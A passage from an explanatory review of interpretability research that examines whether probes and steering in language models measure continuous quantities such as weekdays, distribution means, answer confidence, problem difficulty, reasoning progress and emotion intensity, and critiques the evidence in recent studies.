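| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curved path was clearly better in every case, which is a practical reason to steer along curves. But a curve from Tuesday to Friday has a built-in advantage, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it to pass through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday. The comparison shows that passing through known values is better than passing through the empty middle of the circle, but it is much weaker evidence about the points between Tuesday and Wednesday.

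The smooth change between neighbouring days is also only weak evidence that the points between them have meaning. Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, where activations translate almost directly into word probabilities. At such a layer, moving gradually from an activation for "cat" to one for "dog" could shift probability smoothly from one word to the other, even though there is no animal halfway between them.

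Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a quantity with real intermediate values, the position of a car in a simulated valley. A small network learned to predict the next video frame. Steering it along the curve of positions produced images of the car moving smoothly uphill, while steering it in a straight line produced blurred images and then a sudden jump. The images are better evidence than the accompanying probabilities, which were calculated from each activation's distance to the averages on the curve and so automatically favour the curve.

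### Seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the points between weekdays. They fitted the same kind of curve but steered at layer 2, which leaves the rest of the network to process the change. The prompts were sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train."

Equal steps around the ring hardly changed the output near each weekday but changed it a lot between weekdays, so the response looked like a staircase with seven steps. This difference grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response, which suggests that the smoothness in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment came from steering so late.

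Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity, or how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation near the end of the model. It was lowest in seven zones, one for each day, extending outwards from the ring like spokes. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between days than at the days themselves.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
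| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the ring's dimensions | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The effect is large only along the ring, and in GPT-2 XL it is absent in the other directions. In Llama, the effect weakened but didn't disappear when Gupta and colleagues excluded the weekday names from the output.

Earlier research found that small changes to a model's natural activations tend to have little effect, so low sensitivity may indicate activations that the model normally produces. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody has established how reliable this sign is. A staircase could arise because the code at layer 2 consists of seven separate states, or because the code is continuous and later layers round it to the nearest day. Distinguishing these explanations requires looking for inputs whose activations lie between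 the days.

To test whether times of day fall between the weekdays on the ring, Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences that combined each weekday with 22 clock times. Early times shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as in the earlier experiment on Mistral. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If times were evenly spaced around the ring, midnight would be about 26 degrees from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times.

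The model encodes the time mostly in a direction nearly perpendicular (88 degrees) to the plane of the weekdays. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in the direction that separates late from early times, excluding movement along the ring, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't read the time from the ring.

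Uncertainty between two days might also produce activations between the positions of known days. If a sentence gives Monday and Wednesday equal weight, averaging their positions on the ring gives a point in the direction of Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tested thousands of sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, the activation at the end of the sentence stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days and moved towards the centre. At an even split, it was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. Across five other ways of expressing uncertainty, the activations again formed two clusters when the days were two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the clusters were too close to separate clearly.

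Averaging the activations would have hidden the two clusters. The inward movement fits the idea that an activation's angle encodes the value and its distance from the centre reflects certainty.

Gupta and colleagues examined nearly 50,000 web page extracts that each ended with a day of the week. At first the activations seemed to fill the gaps between days, with a typical scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius. For each extract, they then swapped in the other six days as the final word and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius, and seven separate clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it. A probe that doesn't correct for this shift could wrongly give a position between two days.

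### The mean and spread of a distribution

The mean of a set of numbers can take any value, unlike a weekday. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. Its activations formed one curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700 and another as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200.

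Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to classify nine means spaced 50 apart. Its accuracy rose from 0.87 in the first layer to 0.99 in the last. The weights changed smoothly with the mean, and the researchers could estimate the weights for 350 from those for 300 and 400. This suggests a continuous code, because weights for unrelated categories, such as cats, dogs and horses, wouldn't predict one another. But the code is curved, so a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 did worse the further along the scale they applied it.

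Sarfati and colleagues also steered the last layer's activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway along a straight line, the predicted mean was 500, but the standard deviation was far too large. Along the curve, the mean rose while the standard deviation stayed close to its original 100. The straight path seems to blend the two distributions instead of shifting one, since an equal mixture would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224.

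However, the curve also passes through the averages for known means, which are only 50 apart. An equal mixture of distributions with means of 300 and 350 has a standard deviation of 103, and is almost impossible to distinguish from a single distribution with a mean of 325. The experiment therefore can't show whether the points between known means encode new values or only blends of their neighbours. Narrower distributions would help, because with a standard deviation of 10, a blend of 300 and 350 would have two peaks, while a real intermediate value would have one at 325. Steering at the last layer also has the weakness that Gupta and colleagues identified in the weekday experiment.

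When the numbers in a list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean soon reached 700, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The activation therefore left the curve on which the mean varies and the spread stays fixed while the model adapted. For a distribution of numbers, greater uncertainty is a graded quantity with its own curve, whereas for weekdays it appeared as movement towards the centre.

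### Discrete and continuous quantities

Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays may be especially likely to behave as separate states, because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. A network can remove errors by rounding a noisy activation to the nearest day without losing information, but it would lose information if it rounded a temperature or a probability this way. Their results are good evidence that points between weekdays have no meaning of their own, but we can't infer from them what happens between 20 and 21 degrees. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing colour next.

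Among existing interventions on other quantities, neither Modell's steering of release years nor Cacioli's test on number comparisons measured whether the response changed smoothly or in steps between neighbouring values.

How much neighbouring values overlap in the activations may also matter more than whether the quantity is discrete in the world. Weekdays and character counts are both discrete. For weekdays in Llama, the scatter within each cluster was only about a quarter of the distance between clusters, but for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the probe's typical error was five times the gap between neighbouring counts. With that much overlap, a response with 150 distinct steps would be hard to maintain. The curve of counts is therefore more likely than the weekday ring to give a smooth response, though nobody has yet measured the curve's sensitivity.

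## Can confidence and difficulty be read as numbers?

A model's chance of answering a question correctly can take any value from 0 to 1, but researchers can estimate it only from right and wrong answers. This makes it hard to tell what a confidence probe has learned. A probe that predicts whether the model will answer correctly might be reading the model's confidence in a particular answer, its knowledge of the subject, or the difficulty of the question.

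### Three targets

Suppose a model answers the same question 50 times, choosing its words partly at random, and is right 30 times. On one of these attempts, it gives a wrong answer and says it is 90% confident. A researcher could train a probe on that attempt with any of three targets:

- Correctness, or whether this answer is right. The label is 0.
- Accuracy, or how often the model answers this question correctly. The label is 0.6.
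- Stated confidence, or the probability that the model gives in its reply. The label is 0.9.

A model's accuracy on a question is the fraction of its attempts that are correct. If that fraction is 0.6, the best possible forecast before the model starts to answer is also 0.6, because whether a particular attempt is correct depends on chance. Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath and colleagues (2022).

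### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the measure that Kale used to compare types of probe. It averages the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies over the probability bands, weighting each band b by its number of answers, n_b:

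ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in b − mean probability in b|

Suppose a probe gives five answers a probability of 0.9, and three of them are right. It gives another five a probability of 0.3, and one is right. The gaps between probability and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.1, which average to an ECE of 0.2. The squared errors for the ten answers add up to 2.5, so the Brier score is 0.25.

Platt scaling corrects such a probe without retraining it. It takes the probe's log-odds z and fits two numbers, a and b, to answers with known outcomes:

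p = σ(az + b)

Here the best values are a = 0.59 and b = −0.89, which turn 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.3 into 0.2. The table also includes a forecast that gives every answer the overall success rate of 0.4.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Probe after Platt scaling | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Always 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Platt scaling leaves AUROC unchanged because it keeps the answers in the same order. A low ECE means little without a measure of ranking, as the constant forecast shows. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking.

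Rescaling can also improve the signals that researchers compare with probes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared two probes with four confidence signals computed from a model's output. Before Platt scaling, a small neural network probe had the lowest ECE. After scaling, the output signals generally had lower ECEs than the probes, and the linear probe's Brier score was only slightly better than that of the best output signal (0.184 against 0.187). A probe that has a lower ECE than raw stated confidence may therefore be better scaled without containing any extra information.

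### Predicting accuracy over 50 answers

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, sampled 50 answers to each question from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained ridge probes to predict the share of correct answers from the activation at the end of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, test R² reached 0.55. When they asked the model only to rate its confidence, a probe for the stated confidence reached 0.85.

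A label based on 50 answers is usually within 0.07 of the true accuracy, so label noise probably explains little of the variance that the accuracy probe missed. Fewer answers may be enough to train a probe. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes trained on ten sampled answers per question did about as well as those trained on 100. Noise in individual labels tends to average out when a probe learns from many questions.

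Miao and Ungar conclude that the models encode a good estimate of their own accuracy but fail to output it. They base this partly on finding that the weights of the accuracy and confidence probes are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. This is weak evidence by itself, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and the direction a probe uses to read a quantity can differ from the direction the model uses to encode it. When Miao and Ungar compared differences between class means instead of probe weights, the similarity rose to 0.26 at one layer.

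A removal test gives more convincing evidence that activations hold mostly separate information about accuracy and stated confidence. Miao and Ungar removed from the activations ten directions that predict accuracy, and a new probe for stated confidence still reached 96–99% of the original R². When they instead removed ten directions that predict stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72–96%.

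The relationship also depends on the prompt. When the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, the two differences between class means pointed in partly opposite directions, with a similarity of −0.63 at one layer. Miao and Ungar suggest that the model mistakes effort on a hard problem for engagement and so states more confidence.

They then used the accuracy probe to correct the models' stated confidence, steering the activations on each question just enough to make it match the probe's estimate. On MATH, a set of competition problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. However, they had recalibrated the probe's estimates on separate questions, but not the unsteered stated confidence, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the activations and how much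 from recalibration.

### Using a probe on new questions

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, included the missing comparison. They trained a logistic probe on 10,000 general knowledge questions from TriviaQA to predict whether an answer was correct. The probe read the activation after the model's reasoning and just before its answer. They then tested the probe without changes on three other sets of factual questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

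| Questions | Answers correct | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Xi and colleagues could close the gap on TriviaQA by recalibrating stated confidence with isotonic regression, which works like Platt scaling but can fit any curve that never falls. This lowered the ECE of stated confidence to 0.013. But the same correction left an average ECE of 0.274 on the other three datasets, compared with about 0.06 for the probe. Better scaling alone therefore doesn't explain the probe's advantage on new questions.

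On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers well, but its scores no longer matched the success rate. Its AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.638 for stated confidence, but its ECE was 0.398, compared with 0.045. The model got 94% of these answers right. If the probe's scores were too low in every band, they averaged about 0.55, well below even the 73% success rate on TriviaQA, so a carried-over TriviaQA success rate would not fully explain the error. Stated confidence has a low ECE for the same reason as the constant forecast in the example. A model that nearly always states about 95% confidence will look well calibrated when it is right 94% of the time.

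A similar problem affects probes of language models that judge which of two answers is better. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a judge's verdict was right by minimising the Brier score, the squared error on labels of 0 and 1. For a judge based on Llama 70B, the probe had an ECE of 0.025 on objective questions from its training benchmark, against 0.131 for the judge's stated confidence. On JudgeBench, a hard benchmark that the probe hadn't seen, the probe's ECE rose to 0.077 and that of stated confidence to 0.145.

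On RewardBench, an easier benchmark, stated confidence did better, with an ECE of 0.045 against 0.067 for the probes. It also did better for all six judges in the main comparison. Radharapu and colleagues argue that the probes' caution may be an advantage where accepting a wrong verdict as right has serious consequences. The judges had to express their uncertainty before giving a verdict, so the probes may partly be detecting the uncertainty the judge has just written down.

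These results support using a probe's ranking on a wider range of questions than its probabilities. A user who needs probabilities on a new kind of question should label some examples and use them to refit the scale.

### Teaching a model to state the probe's number

A probe requires access to the model's activations, which users of most commercial models don't have. Xi and colleagues therefore used their probe to create training data. They sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question, replaced the confidence stated in each with the probe's score, and fine-tuned a base version of the model on the edited answers. On the three other sets of factual questions, the average ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113.

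Using the share of correct answers out of 20 as the label lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) only to 0.227. This is surprising because that share estimates accuracy better than the probe's average score does. In a test with ten answers per question, the share's typical error was 0.077, compared with 0.187 for the probe's average score.

To find out why, Xi and colleagues trained two more models on mixed labels. Labels with the probe's ranking and the spread of the measured accuracies gave an ECE of 0.145. Labels with the measured ranking and the probe's spread gave 0.233, so the probe's ranking accounts for most of the benefit. They suggest that a model can learn to state what its activations already encode, but has to memorise any other differences in accuracy question by question. If so, the probe's estimates make better labels than the measured accuracies, despite being less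 accurate, because they leave out differences that the activations don't encode.

### Confidence before any reasoning

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to answer questions about future events using news articles in its prompt. Probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason, predicted with an AUROC of about 0.76 whether its answer would be right.

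Reading later in the model's reasoning barely improved the ranking. The probe that Sarfati and colleagues finally chose read almost to the end, and its AUROC of 0.756 was about equal to the 0.758 of stated confidence. It was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time. The probe measured how pairs of directions varied together across the tokens, which is more complex than a weighted sum of one activation. Simpler probes that took a learned weighted average over the tokens ranked the answers well but were overconfident.

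The model's answers also depend less on its reasoning than one might expect. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger model of the same family answer without reasoning first, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions. Its stated confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90.

A probe could produce these results by detecting whether the prompt contains a likely answer. The 8B model was right 86–94% of the time when the articles in the prompt mentioned the true answer, and only 26–33% of the time when they didn't, so detecting this could be enough to rank forecasts quite well. Such a probe would measure how hard the question is, given the articles, but not how well the model has reasoned.

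### Does the probe read the problem or the attempt?

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, makes this objection to correctness probes in general. Suppose a model gets an easy problem right in nine of ten attempts and a hard one right in one of ten, and a probe gives every attempt at the easy problem a score of 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1. Of the 100 possible pairs of a right attempt and a wrong one, the right attempt scores higher in 81, the two tie in 18, and the wrong attempt scores higher in one. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.90, even though the probe can't distinguish between attempts at the same problem.

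Bulut splits AUROC into two parts:

AUROC = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18, and the AUROC is 0.5 within problems and 0.988 between problems. Many studies collect only one attempt per problem, so λ is 0 and even a very high AUROC can't show that a probe reads anything about the attempt.

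To test how well difficulty alone predicts correctness, Bulut used 192,315 public solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. He predicted whether each solution was right from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, usually just one. This predictor uses neither the text of the solution nor the text of the problem, yet its AUROC was 0.873. Published AUROCs for probes of reasoning models range from 0.79 to 0.95.

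He then rebuilt one of these probes, using solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model that had attempted each of 128 MATH problems 256 times. The probe read the activations at the first four tokens of each solution. Its AUROC was 0.849 over all problems together, but 0.496, or chance, within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts. The overall AUROC also fell to about 0.55 when the probe read the activations 32 tokens into the solution. Bulut's explanation is that the first activations still carry information about the prompt, which fades as the model writes.

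This is strong evidence against interpreting an early reading as a forecast of a particular attempt, but it leaves open whether later activations contain such information. Bulut also trained a new probe after subtracting each problem's average activation, so that it couldn't learn to identify the problem. Its AUROC within problems rose only to 0.556, at token 32. When he trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, nearly all the signal came from three of them. In two of these, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so the probe could have been detecting attempts in which the model skipped its reasoning.

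### Evidence about individual attempts

Other studies have found more information about the attempt in activations recorded after the model has reasoned. Xi and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.65 among answers to the same question in Qwen3-14B, compared with up to 0.95 over all questions. The lower figure is better than chance but no better than counting how often each answer recurs. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote. Xi and colleagues therefore recommend the probe for estimating confidence, not for choosing between answers.

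*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass each activation through the same layers several times. It tested a probe on 73 pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The probe used activations from before the model had stated an answer, and separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.740 (95% interval 0.636 to 0.831). A baseline built from token probabilities and features of the question was right for 52% of the pairs.

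On a second set of 237 pairs, this probe ranked 76% correctly when the wrong answer came earlier than the right one, but only 52% otherwise. The probe may therefore detect how soon the model will commit to an answer. This is a property of the attempt rather than the problem, but detecting it is not the same as detecting that the answer is wrong.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) controls for difficulty in another way, by comparing clean and corrupted versions of the same problem's context. Both versions involve the same problem, so a probe can't distinguish them by identifying the problem. But it could still rely on a surface feature of the altered value, such as its length or units, so the paper also tests its probes on kinds of error left out of training.

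*A Heckler in the Hidden State* subtracts each problem's average activation, as Bulut did, but it picks the layer with the highest AUROC and reports that same score. The highest of many noisy scores will usually be above 0.5 even if every layer is at chance, so such results need a control that repeats the search with shuffled labels.

Sarfati and colleagues kept the question fixed and changed the evidence, either removing articles from the prompt one at a time or adding a misleading one. They then compared the change in the probe's score with the change in the model's stated forecast. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of 1,792 cases, so the probe responds to more than the wording of the question. But the test doesn't answer Bulut's objection, because it doesn't check whether the model's forecasts are right.

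The objection matters when someone wants to stop a failing attempt early or pick the best of several answers. The relevant score for these uses is AUROC within problems, which is modest so far. The objection doesn't matter for sending hard questions to a stronger model, because that requires knowing only how often the present model fails on similar questions. Bulut agrees that probes can help with this.

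### Failures that a correctness probe misses

A correctness probe may also detect some kinds of failure much better than others. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models. They restarted the model from many points in each solution and measured how often it still reached the right answer. This gave three kinds of failure:

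- In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeds, even from the beginning.
- In a near miss, the model could still have succeeded from every point they tested.
- In the remaining failures, success was possible until one particular step and almost impossible after it.

The correctness probe was a small transformer that read the activations at each step of a solution. It was well calibrated overall and had an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.77 for the 8B model.

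Subhnil and colleagues counted a failure as missed if the probe's final score was 0.5 or higher. For the 8B model, the probe missed 81% of failures caused by one fatal step and 47% of near misses. It missed capability gaps about as often as fatal steps. Good calibration doesn't prevent missed failures. If a calibrated probe gives 100 answers a score of 0.8, about 20 are wrong, and a cut-off of 0.5 misses all 20.

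The pattern is also hard to explain if the probe reads only difficulty. Capability gaps occur on the problems that are hardest for the model, so a difficulty probe should catch them most easily, but this probe caught near misses more easily. By the end of a solution, it may be reading how settled the model is on its answer. A model that consistently follows a wrong approach would then look to the probe much like one that is right.

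Xi and colleagues found a similar weakness on multiple-choice questions. On questions where Qwen3-14B kept choosing the same wrong option when the options were reordered, only 4% of its answers were right, but their probe still gave it an average score of 0.67, and its stated confidence was 0.89.

The activations contain some information that distinguishes the kinds of failure. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the success rates of the restarted solutions. For the 8B model, the correctness probe scored a fatal-step failure above a near miss in 76% of pairs, while the new probe did so in only 40%. The two probes differed in several other ways, so the labels may not be the only reason. But for the 4B model, a probe trained to locate the fatal step did no better in any of ten training runs than a rule that guessed the step from the solution's length. There were few restarts at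 each point, so errors in the labels may have hidden some of the signal.

### Difficulty for people and for models

Difficulty can itself be the target of a probe. Researchers usually estimate it with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the chance that a test-taker with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b is

P = σ(θ − b)

A test-taker has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals their ability, and a 73% chance of solving one that is a unit easier. Fitting this formula to many results puts people and problems on the same scale.

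Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict such ratings from activations at the end of the prompt. They used 500 problems from each of three sources and measured rank correlation on problems left out of training. The table gives the best result for each source.

| Problems | Source of the difficulty ratings | Best rank correlation |
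|---|---|---|
| AMC (mathematics competitions) | People's results | 0.88 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | People's results | 0.81 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Language models' results | 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode human difficulty better than difficulty for other models. Their comparison can't establish this, because the two kinds of rating cover different problems. School problems may span a narrower range of difficulty than competition problems, which would make them harder to rank whoever supplies the ratings. A better test would use both kinds of rating for the same problems. The scores are also slightly too high because each is the best over many layers and token positions.

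One experiment tested whether difficulty affects a model's behaviour by steering Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the probe's direction. Steering towards "easy" made its solutions shorter and more accurate, partly because the model no longer repeated itself until it ran out of space. Steering towards "hard" mostly reduced accuracy on medium and hard problems. The direction influences the output, but these results don't show that the model reads a precise amount of difficulty from it.

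Difficulty may also need more than one number. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, analysed language models' results on 1,040 planning problems. A formula with two abilities and two difficulties predicted held-out results better than a single scale did. The formula multiplies the probability of checking individual actions correctly by the probability of working out which states are reachable. Suppose these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 for a model on one problem, and about 0.42 each on another. The model's chance of success is then about 0.18 on both, so a single difficulty rating treats the problems as equal. But if the model got better at checking actions, it would improve much more on the second problem.

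Activations also provide tentative evidence. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) used a difficulty probe to predict how robust a reasoning model's answers are. On 34 test cases, the probe was 12 percentage points more accurate than a prediction from the problem's length, with an interval from 2 to 26 points. In an exploratory analysis, information about difficulty was spread over many directions, so a probe along a single dominant direction could miss much of it.

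### Progress through a chain of reasoning

A user waiting for a long answer might want to know how far the model has got. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) defined progress as a token's position divided by the total length of the reasoning. They split this scale into ten equal bins, so guessing would be right 10% of the time, and trained softmax probes to predict the bin on reasoning of up to 16,000 tokens.

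| Model | Accuracy, up to 16,000 tokens | Accuracy, longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 21.2% |

Exact accuracy understates how well the probes work because it counts near misses as errors. The probe for Qwen3-4B was off by 1.1 bins on average, so it was useful as a rough progress bar. On longer reasoning, its average error rose to 2.0 bins.

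As Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues point out, a probe could achieve these scores by reading the token's position and the expected length of the answer, without tracking progress on the problem. This would also help explain the failure on longer reasoning. In the training data, token 12,000 was always at least 75% of the way through, but in reasoning of 24,000 tokens it is only halfway, so a probe that relied on position would greatly overestimate progress. This is another form of the difficulty confound, since harder problems usually take more tokens.

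Like the length of an answer, progress is partly random. If a model has written 5,000 tokens and could finish after another 5,000 or another 15,000, its progress is either 50% or 25%. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured this ambiguity by sampling several continuations from the same point. The ambiguity was smallest for Qwen3-4B, whose probe was also the most accurate on reasoning of ordinary length.

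## Does a larger projection mean a stronger emotion or pain?

Researchers can check a confidence probe against how often the model's answers are correct, but emotions and pain have no comparable outcome to check against. For emotions, researchers usually project activations onto the difference between the mean activation for texts about an emotion and the mean for other texts. They often interpret a higher projection as a stronger emotion, although they label each text only by which emotion it is about.

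### From categories to a scale

To justify treating this projection as a measure of intensity, researchers would need to show that it correctly ranks texts of known intensity when the emotion is equally clear in all of them. They would also need to show that the same value indicates the same intensity in different contexts, and that adding more of the direction during a run changes the model's behaviour gradually.

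A direction can separate two opposed concepts well without measuring how strongly either is present. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as intellectual honesty and overclaiming. With only eight stories on each side, the directions separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model. But two directions for the same concept, built from different stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. Two such directions can classify the same stories as honest but rank them differently by how honest they are. With hundreds of stories per side, the similarity rose to 0.99, so the direction was reproducible, but that alone doesn't make it a measure of degree.

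Scherbakov and colleagues found that raw readings for different concepts can have different averages and spreads, so they convert them to z-scores, or standard deviations above the average for a reference set of texts. A high z-score means that a reading is unusual for the reference set, which isn't the same as intense. Suppose fear readings average 0.02 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A reading of 0.05 then has a z-score of 3. If the reference set is instead hospital conversations, with an average of 0.04 and the same standard deviation, the same reading has a z-score of 1.

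### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the best-known study of this kind, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word or its synonyms. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every word. They averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, then over all the stories for an emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. They then removed the main directions along which the activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues.

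The list treats degrees of an emotion as separate categories. "Annoyed", "angry" and "furious" each have a vector, so a story about mild irritation contributes to the average that the researchers subtract to get the "angry" vector, rather than serving as an example of low anger. A simple way to test whether the "angry" vector tracks degree would be to project new stories for all three words onto it and see whether the projections increase from "annoyed" to "angry" to "furious".

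Sofroniew and colleagues found an axis related to intensity. The second principal component of the 171 emotion vectors had a correlation of 0.66 with people's ratings of arousal, which is high for "outraged" and low for "nostalgic". But this axis separates kinds of emotion and doesn't measure how outraged a particular character is. It is also less robust than the axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B. The arousal correlation was 0.67, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

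Vocabulary could explain much of the evidence that the vectors detect emotions. Barenholtz used similar stories about 12 emotions, written by another model that was also told not to name the emotion. Averaged static word embeddings separated each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics. The static embedding of the emotion's name reached 0.75 to 0.80 without any training stories. A story that never mentions grief can still contain "funeral" and "tears", and adding more such words could increase the projection even if the grief didn't become deeper.

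### Changing only a number

Sofroniew and colleagues therefore also used prompts in which only a number changes, such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The doses ran from 500 to 16,000 mg, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The researchers measured the activation just before the model's reply. As the dose becomes dangerous, the "afraid" reading rises and the "calm" reading falls, according to Anthropic's summary.

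In a related test, a user said the pain was gone and asked for more Tylenol after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg. Early layers showed no clear difference at the changed digit. In later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for the larger dose, especially just before the reply. The user sounded cheerful in both versions, so the reading reflects the danger or the reply the model is preparing, not the user's mood.

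As Barenholtz notes, averaged word vectors can't test these prompts. A sentence's score is the average of its words' scores, so a number contributes the same amount whatever it counts. If "8000" scores 0.5 higher than "1000" on a fear direction, any ten-word sentence scores 0.05 higher with "8000", whether it describes milligrams of Tylenol or steps walked. A higher score therefore wouldn't show whether the method had registered an overdose.

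The dose prompts are the best evidence that an emotion vector can follow degree, but the reading could also rise because a larger dose makes it more likely that the user is in danger at all, as well as making the danger worse. A reading halfway up the range could mean moderate fear or an even chance of strong fear. These are hard to tell apart because the readings were taken just before the reply, where activations predict its tone. Over eight other prompts, emotion readings at that point correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

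An experiment could separate these explanations by varying dose and certainty independently, for example by comparing "I definitely took 5,000 mg" with "I may have taken 16,000 mg". Human ratings of how frightening each prompt is would also help, because a rising curve alone doesn't show that equal steps in the reading correspond to equal steps in fear.

### Preferences and steering

Emotion readings also correlate with the model's choices between activities. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score. Across activities, this score had a correlation of 0.71 with the "blissful" reading and −0.74 with the "hostile" reading. But the activities fall into eight groups, including helpful and unsafe ones, and a vector that only separated unsafe activities from the rest could also correlate strongly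 with the scores. Correlations within each group would be better evidence that the readings measure degree.

They then steered the model while it processed half of the activities, adding an emotion vector half as long as a typical activation. "Blissful" raised the scores of these activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with an emotion had a correlation of 0.85 with the original correlation between that emotion's reading and preference. This is good evidence that the directions affect choices, but they tested only one steering strength, so the results don't show whether half the strength would have half the effect.

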